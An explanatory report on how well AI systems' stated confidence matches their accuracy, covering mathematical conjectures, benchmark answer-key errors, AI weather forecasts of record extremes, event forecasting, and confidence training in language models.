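| Questions | GPT-4o: stated | GPT-4o: right | o3: stated | o3: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
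| Science trivia | 92% | 97% | 83% | 98% |
| Reading comprehension | 79% | 93% | 76% | 98% |
| Logic puzzles | 86% | 36% | 82% | 97% |

GPT-4o answered about a third of the logic puzzles correctly and nearly all of the reading questions, yet it was more confident about the puzzles. The same puzzles were easy for o3, a reasoning model, which was underconfident about them. Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question, so later models could be underconfident on the kinds of problems where today's models are badly overconfident.

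The simplest explanation is statistical. Making a task harder lowers accuracy directly, but it lowers confidence only as far as the model detects the difficulty. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will vary too little, and the model will be overconfident wherever its accuracy is low. On the life-expectancy questions, each 10-point increase in difficulty added about 7 points of overconfidence for ordinary chat models but less than 2 for reasoning models. Some models had probably memorized parts of the official life tables, but the effect remained when Michael and colleagues kept only the answers that showed no sign of memorization.

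This explanation predicts overconfidence on open conjectures but doesn't account for its size. On the hardest life-expectancy questions, where the true probability was also about 10%, the gap was about 25 points, half of what Khaitan and colleagues found. Much of the difference could come from the 50% threshold. Another difference is that the model selected conjectures it expected to resolve, whereas the researchers set the life-expectancy questions.

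### Does confidence improve once there is a proof?

A model can examine a proof it has finished, so its confidence at that point might be more reliable than a forecast made before starting. The best evidence comes from Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on 700 problems listed as open in a database of Erdős's questions. Aletheia's built-in checker, which assesses its solutions in ordinary mathematical language, passed 212 as potentially correct. Mathematicians then graded the 212 and reached a definite verdict on 200.

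| Verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Valid, but for a misreading of the problem | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct answer to the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Aletheia did not state probabilities, so these results don't give a calibration error. But passing a solution is a rough expression of confidence, and more than two-thirds of the solutions that passed were fundamentally flawed. The results also show how much calibration depends on what counts as correct. A system that stated 30% confidence in each solution would have been almost perfectly calibrated if any valid proof counted (31.5%), but its confidence would have been nearly five times too high if only proofs that answered Erdős's intended question counted.

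The figure of 13 out of 700 is not Aletheia's success rate on open problems, because the mathematicians did not grade the 488 solutions that its checker rejected, and many of the 13 problems weren't really open. Feng and colleagues at one point counted nine new solutions. *From Solvers to Research*, a 2026 survey, records a later count of five new solutions and eight already in the literature, which Feng and colleagues have since revised to four and nine. Experts did not always agree on correctness either. Of the five mathematicians who graded one proof, four accepted it and the fifth thought that an important step lacked rigor, and they still disagreed after discussing it.

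Newer systems write better proofs, but their errors can still be hard to see. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) collected 39 solutions by four AI systems to ten research problems and sent each to at least two expert referees. The referees often found that a solution covered the routine parts in careful detail but glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. A checker that gives credit for careful detail would overrate such proofs. This may partly explain why so many of Aletheia's flawed solutions passed, although Feng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

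### What do the scores on Humanity's Last Exam show?

Far more models have calibration results on Humanity's Last Exam than on open problems. Its questions have known answers, so it doesn't test frontier research, but it is one of the hardest broad tests for which confidence is reported. In February 2026, Scale Labs listed calibration errors of 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro (46% accuracy), 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 (34% accuracy) and 49% for GPT-5 Pro (32% accuracy). Among models with accuracy below 10%, errors range from 69% to 89%.

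In these figures, some of the apparent improvement in calibration comes automatically from higher accuracy. A model that always states 100% confidence has a calibration error roughly equal to its error rate, so that error falls as the model gets more answers right. We can use this always-certain model as a baseline for the Scale Labs results.

| Place on leaderboard | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% certain |
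|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 54.8% | 39% | about 45% |
| 2nd | 46.5% | 20% | about 54% |
| 3rd | 46.4% | 51% | about 54% |
| Last | 2.7% | 89% | about 97% |

By this comparison, the most accurate model is only slightly better calibrated than one whose stated confidence is always 100%, and the third most accurate is barely better than that baseline. The second most accurate is much better calibrated, though its accuracy is almost the same as the third's. A model's accuracy on these questions is therefore a poor guide to its calibration. Some newer entries can't be compared this way, because the leaderboard gives no calibration error for them. Sonnet 5.5, for example, is listed only with an accuracy of 46.1%.

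### Wrong answer keys

Calibration errors measured on Humanity's Last Exam are accurate only if its answer key is right. If a share f of the reference answers is wrong, and a model with true accuracy a never matches a wrong one, its measured accuracy will be about (1 − f) × a. With 20% of the key wrong, a perfectly calibrated model would score 72% on answers given with 90% confidence and appear 18 points overconfident. On answers given with 10% confidence, it would score 8% and appear only 2 points overconfident. Faulty keys therefore distort measured calibration most for models that are confident and usually right.

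Hard benchmarks are especially likely to contain wrong reference answers. Humanity's Last Exam received over 70,000 questions, and about 13,000 were left after it rejected those that leading models could answer. A question with a wrong reference answer will usually pass this kind of screen, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. If only 3% of the submissions had wrong answers and all of these passed, they would have made up 16% of the questions left for human reviewers to check.

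In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions with the help of outside experts. They confirmed 668 without changes, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. They then compared models on the original and corrected versions of the text-only questions. The first two columns of results below cover only the questions where the problem or the answer needed correcting.

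| Model | Accuracy, corrected questions | Calibration error, corrected questions | Calibration error, full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% → 49% | 74% → 45% | 56% → 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% → 52% | 63% → 28% | 45% → 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% → 50% | 59% → 27% | 40% → 32% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% → 47% | 70% → 28% | 56% → 46% |

On the corrected questions, much of the apparent overconfidence came from errors in the benchmark. On the full set, the corrections reduced the calibration error by between an eighth and a fifth, depending on the model. The true effect could be larger, since the 689 unsettled questions may contain more wrong answers. It could also be smaller, because the new answer key may favor answers that AI models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues used disagreement with models to help find suspect answers, and models proposed some of the repairs. However, human experts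 made the final decisions, and an earlier audit by the research organization FutureHouse had already estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

Models showed some sensitivity to faulty questions, since their average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points after defective problem statements were repaired. But after all the corrections, calibration errors on the full set still ranged from 32% to 49% for the four models above, and reached 63% for another. Faulty answer keys also can't explain the hard-easy effect on the life-expectancy questions, whose true probabilities come from official tables, or the gap on the 87 conjectures, which had no answer key.

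Errors in answer keys become a bigger problem as models overtake the people who write the keys. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics that would each typically take a world expert about a day or less. They at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When they rechecked these with the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and the model's answer was right in every such case. Its final score was 49 out of 50. If five of the 50 reference answers had been wrong and nobody had rechecked them, the model would have scored 44, or 88%, and a perfectly calibrated confidence of 98% would have looked 10 points too high.

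Rechecking only the answers where a strong model disagrees with the key can raise the model's score but rarely lower it, because nobody rechecks answers where the model and the key are wrong in the same way. Such matches should be uncommon with free-form numerical answers, unless the model and the expert relied on the same faulty paper.

### How much do newer models change?

GPT-6 Astra appeared in September 2026, after the 100-conjecture study ended, and is clearly stronger than the GPT-5.6 generation. On the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, which Bloom selected for their interest and difficulty, GPT-5.6 Sol resolved none within the $300 limit, while a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two. With further attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra resolved five. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have also solved some much more famous problems, including the Navier–Stokes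 problem. The 10% success rate is therefore out of date as a measure of AI ability, and a newer model that gave the same probabilities would have a smaller gap between its confidence and its success rate.

Announcements of solved problems aren't enough to measure how reliable AI confidence is on open research problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out, following the mathematician Terence Tao, that laboratories publicize successes and seldom disclose failed attempts. Estimating calibration requires data on both, along with probabilities stated before the attempts. Khaitan and colleagues tested only one model and suggest repeating their experiment with Claude Fable 5.1.

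Some evidence suggests that good forecasts are possible. In repeated attempts on the Erdős conjectures, GPT-6 Astra resolved one conjecture six times out of six and another four times out of four. It tried 56 others two to five times each, 172 attempts in all, and resolved none. Outcomes this consistent suggest that success depends mostly on the problem, not on luck. A model that could recognize the relevant features could give probabilities close to 0% or 100% for most of the conjectures and be right about nearly all of them.

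To be calibrated on open research problems, a model's confidence would have to vary enormously between problems that look equally advanced. GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the physics calculations right but resolved only 3% of the Erdős conjectures in the standard test, although both sets consist of research-level problems whose solutions were not publicly available. The physics problems mostly call for adapting known techniques and need only a final answer, while the conjectures need a complete formal proof. The model would have to distinguish the two kinds of problem and average about 98% confidence on the physics problems and about 3% on the conjectures. Neither study reports the model's stated confidence.

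## How reliable are forecasts of events without precedent?

Local weather records are broken somewhere in the world every year, and forecasters learn the outcome within days. This makes weather one of the few fields where researchers can study many unprecedented events. Most of their studies measure accuracy, or how close a forecast came to what happened. Many AI weather models are deterministic. They give a single value for the temperature at a certain place and time, without a probability, so their calibration can't be tested. Researchers can test calibration in newer probabilistic models, which produce many possible forecasts.

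### Record heat, cold and wind

The largest test is *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026). They used ERA5, a detailed reconstruction of past weather, to find the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind from 1979 to 2017 in each of 244,450 land grid cells for each calendar month. Any later reading beyond those limits counted as a record, so a warm April afternoon could be a record even where July is always hotter. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

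Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' high-resolution model, which calculates the weather from physical equations. The AI models were all trained almost entirely on the same years of ERA5. Over the whole of 2020, they were more accurate than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made), except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record-breaking weather alone, HRES was more accurate than all three at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest at short lead times.

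The AI models predicted too few records. Their forecasts were typically too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too calm for wind records. The errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the old record was broken, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES also tended to underestimate heat and wind records, but much less than the AI models did.

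The table shows correlations between forecasts made two days ahead and the outcomes, from a preprint of the same study, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025). Each forecast and each outcome counts as a yes if it passed the old record and a no if it didn't. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Type of record | HRES and actual records | AI models and actual records | AI models and each other |
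|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.60 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.60–0.64 |
| Cold | 0.65 | 0.36–0.43 | 0.52–0.60 |
| Wind | 0.56 | 0.21–0.31 | 0.34–0.40 |

For every type of record, the AI models' forecasts were closer to each other than to the observed weather. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models share biases from their common training data. A forecaster who ran all three and treated their agreement as independent confirmation would have been too confident.

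One heatwave can break records in many neighboring cells, so the number of records overstates the amount of evidence. But HRES also did better in 2018, when the Pacific had a different climate pattern, and it did better when Zhang and colleagues kept only the largest record per month in each cell.

### Should a good forecast predict the record?

Judging forecasts only on days when records were broken selects cases by their outcome, which can make even an ideal forecaster look bad. Suppose that everything known two days ahead points to 38°C, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the old record is 40°C. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is a 16% chance of a new record, and the temperature on record-breaking days averages about 41°C. The best single forecast is still 38°C, even though it is about 3 degrees too low on average when the record is broken. A model that always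 gives the best single forecast in such situations will never predict a record.

Deterministic AI models are often trained to minimize squared error, which pushes their forecasts towards this kind of average. We should therefore expect some underprediction of records, and it doesn't show that the models would get the 16% wrong. The wider problem, which meteorologists call the forecaster's dilemma, is that a test restricted to extreme outcomes gives better scores to models that predict extremes too often.

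Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by selecting cases in which both HRES and the version of GraphCast tuned for operational use had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES was still more accurate, although there were far fewer such cases. The large gap at short lead times is also hard to explain by averaging alone, because forecasts a day or two ahead usually have little uncertainty to average over. The AI models probably do have trouble with values beyond their training data. The study did not test how well they would estimate the probability of a record.

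### What happens when a model has never seen a strong storm?

An experiment can isolate the effect of precedent by controlling what a model has seen. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with an AI model called FourCastNet. They made five versions of its training data, which covered 1979 to 2015:

- the full data;
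- the data without any moment when the air pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data;
- the data with a quarter removed at random, but with all the strong cyclones kept;
- the data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific only;
- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only.

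They trained five copies of FourCastNet on each version of the training data and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. For one of these, Hurricane Lee, they ran 255 forecasts per version, combining the five copies with 51 slightly different starting conditions. When the training data included strong cyclones, nearly all the forecasts reached Category 5, which corresponds to a pressure below 970 hPa in ERA5. When it didn't, Lee weakened at first and then recovered slowly in every forecast, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. Randomly removing a quarter of the data did little harm, so the failure was due to the missing storms rather than the smaller amount of data.

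The results for all 20 cyclones were similar. Some forecasts began when the cyclone was already stronger than any in the reduced training data. In those cases, the model predicted that the cyclone would weaken towards the strengths in that data.

This experiment also measured accuracy, but it gives a hint about confidence. None of the forecasts from the model trained without strong cyclones had Lee reaching Category 5, which is a 0% chance if we treat the share of forecasts as a probability. That isn't a fair test of calibration, because Sun and colleagues made the differences in starting conditions small and did not design the set of forecasts to produce probabilities. But they remark that nothing in the forecast signaled that it was wrong. Comparing the five separately trained copies of the model would not have revealed the mistake either, because all five made it.

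Ordinary tests would not have revealed this failure, because the model trained without strong cyclones was about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones.

Training on strong cyclones from another ocean helped. Models trained without strong cyclones from either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic forecast Category 5 cyclones in the missing region much better than the model trained without any strong cyclones. For three of 13 cyclones in the western Pacific, the forecasts were about as good as those from the model trained on the full data. Storms outside the tropics did not help, even though all the training data included many with equally low pressure. These storms get their energy differently, and their winds have a different relationship to pressure. Precedents were useful if they worked in the same way as the new storm, and similar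 pressure alone was not enough.

Sun and colleagues tested only one model and one type of extreme weather, because training 25 copies already took a lot of computing power. They expect other AI weather models to have the same limitation, since those models learn in much the same way, but describe this as speculation.

### Was Dubai's rainfall really unprecedented?

In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai with 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over an area of 100 by 100 kilometers. The most in the AI models' training data for that area was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, found that GraphCast and AIFS, the European Centre's AI model, both forecast a peak of over 50 mm five days ahead. GraphCast still forecast over 40 mm eight days ahead. Both models forecast far more rain than the local record in their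 training data, which seems to contradict the cyclone experiment.

The explanation appears to be that the storm was unprecedented only for Dubai. The training data contained many storms of the same type, with as much rain or more, elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. To test whether these had helped, Sun and colleagues trained GraphCast further on data altered so that rainfall from such storms outside the Dubai area never exceeded 30 mm. They left the data for Dubai unchanged. The rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm, although the model still predicted the wind and pressure patterns correctly and its global accuracy hardly changed.

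They call this "translocation", to distinguish it from extrapolation, in which a model learns about strong events from weaker ones. They found no evidence of extrapolation. The result answers the reference class problem for this one event. "Rainfall from this type of storm" was a much better class than "rainfall in Dubai" for judging whether GraphCast had relevant experience. But establishing this required an experiment on the training data, carried out after the storm.

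Precedents in the training data didn't always lead to accurate forecasts. Sun and colleagues also looked at the five wettest storms of this type between 2020 and 2023, which each brought at least 90 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's training data included rainfall of up to 126 mm, yet its five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm. This is partly because the models smooth out fine detail, especially at longer lead times. Fuxi's forecast for Dubai peaked at only about 25 mm five days ahead, compared with 44 mm one day ahead.

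A storm can also be unusual in its path rather than its strength. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse than them on the rare tracks that turned suddenly.

*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 studies and concluded that physics-based models still have an advantage over AI models on record-breaking events. Only a handful of the studies dealt explicitly with such events, and results vary from case to case. Three to four days before a record-breaking cold front crossed the US High Plains in December 2022, AI models predicted its timing and location better than the physics-based models used by weather services, but they did not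 reproduce the extreme drop in temperature. The researchers who studied that front speculate that the AI models had learned how fast such fronts typically move, and that this one happened to move at that speed.

### Are the newer weather models better calibrated?

The weather researcher Leonardo Olivetti points out in Tandon (2026), *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, that the AI models in the study of weather records belong to an older generation. Newer models are often probabilistic. They produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts for the same days, and the share of forecasts in which an event occurs serves as its probability. Zhang and colleagues expect these models to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same historical data. But Zhang's colleague Sebastian Engelke told Tandon that models producing several possible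 futures are more likely to capture a record.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, October 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It compares the accuracy and calibration of three probabilistic AI models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, with those of the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones.

The AI models were better at predicting where a cyclone would go. Chalumeau and colleagues turned each ensemble's predicted positions into a probability map and measured the probability density at the cyclone's actual position. FGN did better than the physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the 41 cyclones from 2025 that had enough data, and GenCast did better on 78%. The difference in average scores means that FGN typically gave the true position about two and a half times as much probability density as the physics-based ensemble did. The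 results for 2021 to 2023 were closer, with GenCast ahead on 68% of 106 cyclones and FourCastNet 3 ahead on 58%. These scores depend on both how close a forecast was and whether it expressed the right amount of uncertainty, so they don't measure calibration separately.

Chalumeau and colleagues tested the calibration of wind speed forecasts directly by checking where the actual value ranked among the forecasts. In 2025 each ensemble had 49 forecasts. If an ensemble is calibrated, the actual wind should be stronger than all 49 about one time in 50, and weaker than all 49 equally often. With the AI models, GenCast and FGN, both happened too often during much of the forecast period, especially winds stronger than every forecast. Their ensembles were therefore too narrow, which means they were overconfident. The physics-based ensemble was too wide, and so underconfident, but the AI models still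 had better scores overall.

The forecaster's dilemma applies here too. The study included only storms that eventually reached hurricane strength, but the forecasts began before anyone knew which storms would. A calibrated ensemble would include some futures in which the storm never develops, so its winds would look too weak for the storms in the study. This probably explains some of the AI models' weak winds, but is unlikely to explain all of them, because the physics-based ensemble was tested on storms selected the same way and its winds were much closer to the right strength.

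Most of these cyclones were not unprecedented, and Chalumeau and colleagues did not report calibration separately for the rarest ones. The study therefore shows that probabilistic AI models can forecast dangerous and fairly rare weather very well, but not whether the models' probabilities are reliable for record-breaking events. Messori and colleagues mention one encouraging case, a record heatwave in northern China in June 2023, for which an AI ensemble's probabilities scored better than the European Centre's, although both ensembles underestimated the heat in the northeast on average. They add that independent tests of such models on record-breaking events are largely lacking.

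Google DeepMind's hurricane forecasts are the best-known success. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), its model had been the most accurate of the 2026 season as of September 10 and had beaten the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. These results measure accuracy, not calibration, and they cover whole seasons, in which most storms resemble earlier ones.

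Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025 with winds of 185 mph, was a harder test. A week before landfall, forecast models disagreed about its path, and Michigan Public (2025) reports that DeepMind's model correctly predicted both the path and the Category 5 strength. AI models therefore do not always underestimate the strongest storms. Melissa was one of the strongest Atlantic hurricanes ever recorded, but the success is compatible with what Sun and colleagues found, because there had been many earlier Category 5 cyclones and a model trained on such storms can forecast another.

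### How well do language models forecast world events?

Language models can state a probability for almost any future event, so researchers can score those probabilities directly. ForecastBench, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests models and people on events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so a model cannot have seen the answers in its training data.

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published a comparison of language models with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters did better, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best language model at the time. The institute projected from the trend that language models would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January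 2028. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4.5, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best ones can do now.

Systems built around a language model can forecast better than the model alone. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report, evaluates a system that searches the news and combines several forecasts. It found the system about as accurate as superforecasters on ForecastBench questions, but less accurate than the market price on a harder set of questions from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. The system also applies a statistical correction to the model's probabilities, and this correction depends on past questions being a good guide to new ones.

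None of these scores measures calibration alone, and they combine questions with very different numbers of precedents. Many ForecastBench questions come from regularly updated data, such as stock prices and temperatures, which have thousands of earlier values. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and some of those concern events that have never happened. ForecastBench reports separate scores for the two sources, but a market question can be about a routine interest rate decision or a first war between two countries. A good overall score could therefore hide poor calibration on questions with few precedents.

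Researchers should be able to measure how reliable forecasts of unprecedented events are by having people rate, before each outcome is known, how many close precedents the question has, and then comparing calibration at each level. A single event can't test calibration, but a few thousand could show whether it tends to get worse as precedents become scarcer.

### How did people do on an unprecedented AI achievement?

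People have the same difficulty, for example when forecasting progress in AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI and other risks, including when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school students. In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reached a gold-medal score by solving five of the six problems. Participants had also forecast how well AI would do on three standard tests by mid-2025, and the institute later calculated the probability they had given to results as good as the actual ones.

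| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad (by the end of 2025) | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The Olympiad result alone doesn't show that the superforecasters were miscalibrated, though it favors the experts' forecast over theirs by a factor of 3.7 (8.6 ÷ 2.3). All four outcomes together look much worse for the superforecasters. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But they were far from independent, because all four depended on how fast AI would improve. Someone who misjudged that would have been wrong about all four,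 so together they may be little stronger as evidence of miscalibration than a single result.

The superforecasters had earned their reputation mostly on questions about politics and economics that were settled within a year or so. Despite that record, their forecasts of AI progress three years ahead were evidently unreliable. Like the AI weather models, they gave too little probability to outcomes far beyond what had been seen before.

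This doesn't show that forecasters generally underestimate the probability of unprecedented events. The Olympiad question is famous because the outcome was surprising, and choosing it for that reason is another case of the forecaster's dilemma. Across all the tournament questions settled by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, although the experts did better on AI questions. A fair test would also count the unprecedented events that forecasters called unlikely and that did not happen, which attract much less attention.

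## What does a model learn when it is trained to state its confidence?

Language models can get feedback on their confidence, much as superforecasters do on their past forecasts. Developers give a model many questions with known answers and adjust it whenever its confidence is too high or too low. This often produces good calibration on similar questions. Whether the model is also well calibrated on unfamiliar questions depends on what it has learned. It could learn how accurate it is on each kind of question, or it could learn to detect how strongly it favors one answer over the others. Either could produce good calibration on familiar questions.

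### Separating accuracy from consistency

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, designed an experiment that can tell these apart. They trained ten small open-weight models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering a question, each model had to predict its own accuracy, defined as the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. A probe read the prediction from the model's internal activations.

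The researchers kept whole topics out of the training data and used them for testing. In medicine, they trained on 18 topics, such as surgery and pharmacology, and tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin. In arithmetic, they tested on easy multiplication after training on easy addition, easy subtraction and harder multiplication. The arithmetic test was therefore much closer to its training data than the medical test was.

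They compared the trained confidence with both accuracy and output consistency, which is how often a model gives the same answer to the same question, whether or not the answer is right. They calculated consistency from the probabilities p that the model gives to the M options:

consistency = 1 − H ÷ log M, where H = −Σ p log p

H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. Here are four made-up cases with four options each.

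| Case | Probability of right option | Probability of most likely wrong option | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fact | 99% | 0.3% | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Repeated error | 0.3% | 99% | 0.003 | 0.95 |
| Torn between two options | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pure guess | 25% | 25% | 0.25 | 0 |

The model is equally consistent on the known fact and the repeated error, although it is almost always right on the first and almost always wrong on the second. Confidence based only on consistency would be equally high for both.

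### Which one did confidence follow?

Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy on the test topics (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73. Yax and colleagues also switched from asking for a percentage to reading confidence with a probe at the same time, so some of the improvement may come from that change.

On the medical test, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On the arithmetic test, the reverse was true, with correlations of 0.99 for accuracy and 0.84 for consistency. The other models mostly showed the same pattern. These correlations don't measure how well calibrated the confidence was.

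The medical model's errors in confidence are what one would expect if it relied on consistency. Its confidence was about right on questions it reliably got right, slightly too low on questions it got right some of the time, and far too high on many questions it reliably got wrong. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, although its accuracy on many questions was lower. Consistency alone gives no reason to predict less than 25%. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options has an accuracy of exactly 25%, and its average accuracy should rise as it favors one option more strongly, provided it does better than chance.

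The two kinds of learning also appeared at different times. On the science and medical questions, the models' confidence first followed their consistency, on both the training questions and the test topics. With more training, it followed accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed consistency on the test topics. The models had apparently learned how accurate they were on particular training questions, which helped little on other questions.

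Models whose confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic also switched to tracking consistency on science and medicine. Yax and colleagues then measured how far each test question was from the training data, using a model that represents texts with similar meanings as nearby points. Confidence on more distant questions tended to be closer to consistency than to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49, so distance accounts for only about a quarter of the variation.

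One such cause could be how visible a question's difficulty is. Multiplication gets harder as the numbers get longer, so a model can learn a general rule about which arithmetic questions it gets wrong. But a question about a rare eye disease may look no harder than one about a common one. Arithmetic questions alone are not enough, because models trained on science or medicine followed consistency even on those questions. The experiment can't fully separate visible difficulty from closeness to the training data, though, because it had no factual test that was clearly as close to that data as easy multiplication was.

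### Errors that a model repeats

On unfamiliar questions, this kind of training may teach a model to report doubt when its answers vary, but not to detect errors that it makes every time. Yax and colleagues suggest this is because the text that models learn from contains false claims, which can leave the same internal signal as true ones. For example, a model trained only on medical texts from before the 1980s would probably blame stomach ulcers on stress and acid every time, because doctors had not yet identified the bacterium that causes many of them.

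A model whose confidence rises with how consistently it gives the same answer can still be well calibrated in a field where most of its highly consistent answers are right. In a field where only half of them are right, the same confidence would be far too high, and lowering it wouldn't help anyone tell the repeated errors from the right answers. This may well happen with unprecedented events and frontier research, where the standard answer is more likely to be wrong.

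*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that as models grow, the errors a model repeats on every attempt stay about as common or become more common, while other errors become much rarer. All four types of error detection it tested did badly on the repeated errors. Adding evidence from a second model's activations helped considerably, because different models often repeat different errors.

The experiment by Yax and colleagues is clearly limited as a guide to current systems because its models were small and answered without reasoning first. Some of the measured consistency could also reflect a preference for a particular option letter. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that this kind of preference explained a meaningful share of the agreement between repeated answers to multiple-choice science questions.

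In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked larger models to answer a question and state their confidence, and then, in a separate step, to either submit the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The pattern also held for four reasoning models. This is only parallel evidence, because Kumaran didn't train the models to state their confidence, and submitting an answer is not the same as giving it consistently.

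Reasoning reduces the number of errors but seems to make the remaining ones more consistent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two models that can answer with or without reasoning. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, two wrong answers by the smaller model to the same problem matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% of the time with it. The match rate rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks. The share of problems the models got wrong more often than right fell from about 37% to 14%. Users of a reasoning model may therefore need to be warned of errors less often, but checking whether its repeated answers agree would be a less reliable way to detect those errors.

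### Evidence that calibration transfers

Other studies found that confidence training on one subject helped a great deal on others. The method in *CALIBER*, from the research group Cohere Labs, rewards a model for correct answers and for confidence that matches its results. The model states its confidence before and after reasoning. All the training problems were in mathematics and had numerical answers, but the researchers also tested the models on graduate-level science (GPQA), general trivia (TriviaQA) and harder factual questions (SimpleQA). The table gives results for a model with 7 billion parameters, then one with 30 billion. The comparison models received a reward only for correct answers.

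| Test | Accuracy | ECE, comparison models | ECE, CALIBER | AUROC, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78% / 82% | 0.211 / 0.162 | 0.028 / 0.022 | 0.81 / 0.80 |
| GPQA | 38% / 58% | 0.609 / 0.400 | 0.093 / 0.025 | 0.59 / 0.73 |
| TriviaQA | 63% / 57% | 0.317 / 0.418 | 0.082 / 0.111 | 0.81 / 0.86 |
| SimpleQA | 5% / 5% | 0.789 / 0.942 | 0.296 / 0.399 | 0.67 / 0.67 |

The trivia results are the most impressive, because the stated confidence was fairly well calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones well. On GPQA, the smaller model's low calibration error is less informative. Its stated confidence averaged about 43% and it was right 38% of the time, but its confidence was only slightly higher on right answers (47%) than on wrong ones (41%). Its Brier score of 0.246 was a little worse than the 0.236 it would have received by stating 38% every time. The larger model did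 much better than a constant forecast would have.

On SimpleQA, the two models got only 5% of the answers right but still stated average confidences of about 35% and 45%. This is a big improvement over the comparison models, but a user who took the stated confidences literally would greatly overestimate the models' accuracy.

One experiment in *CALIBER* also shows how little we can learn about transfer from a good result on familiar questions. The researchers normally train the confidence a model states before reasoning to match its success rate over many attempts, and the confidence it states after reasoning to match whether that particular answer is right. When they swapped these two targets, the smaller model's calibration error in mathematics was about the same (0.024 with the swap and 0.028 without it), but its error on SimpleQA was much higher (0.529 with the swap and 0.296 without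 it).
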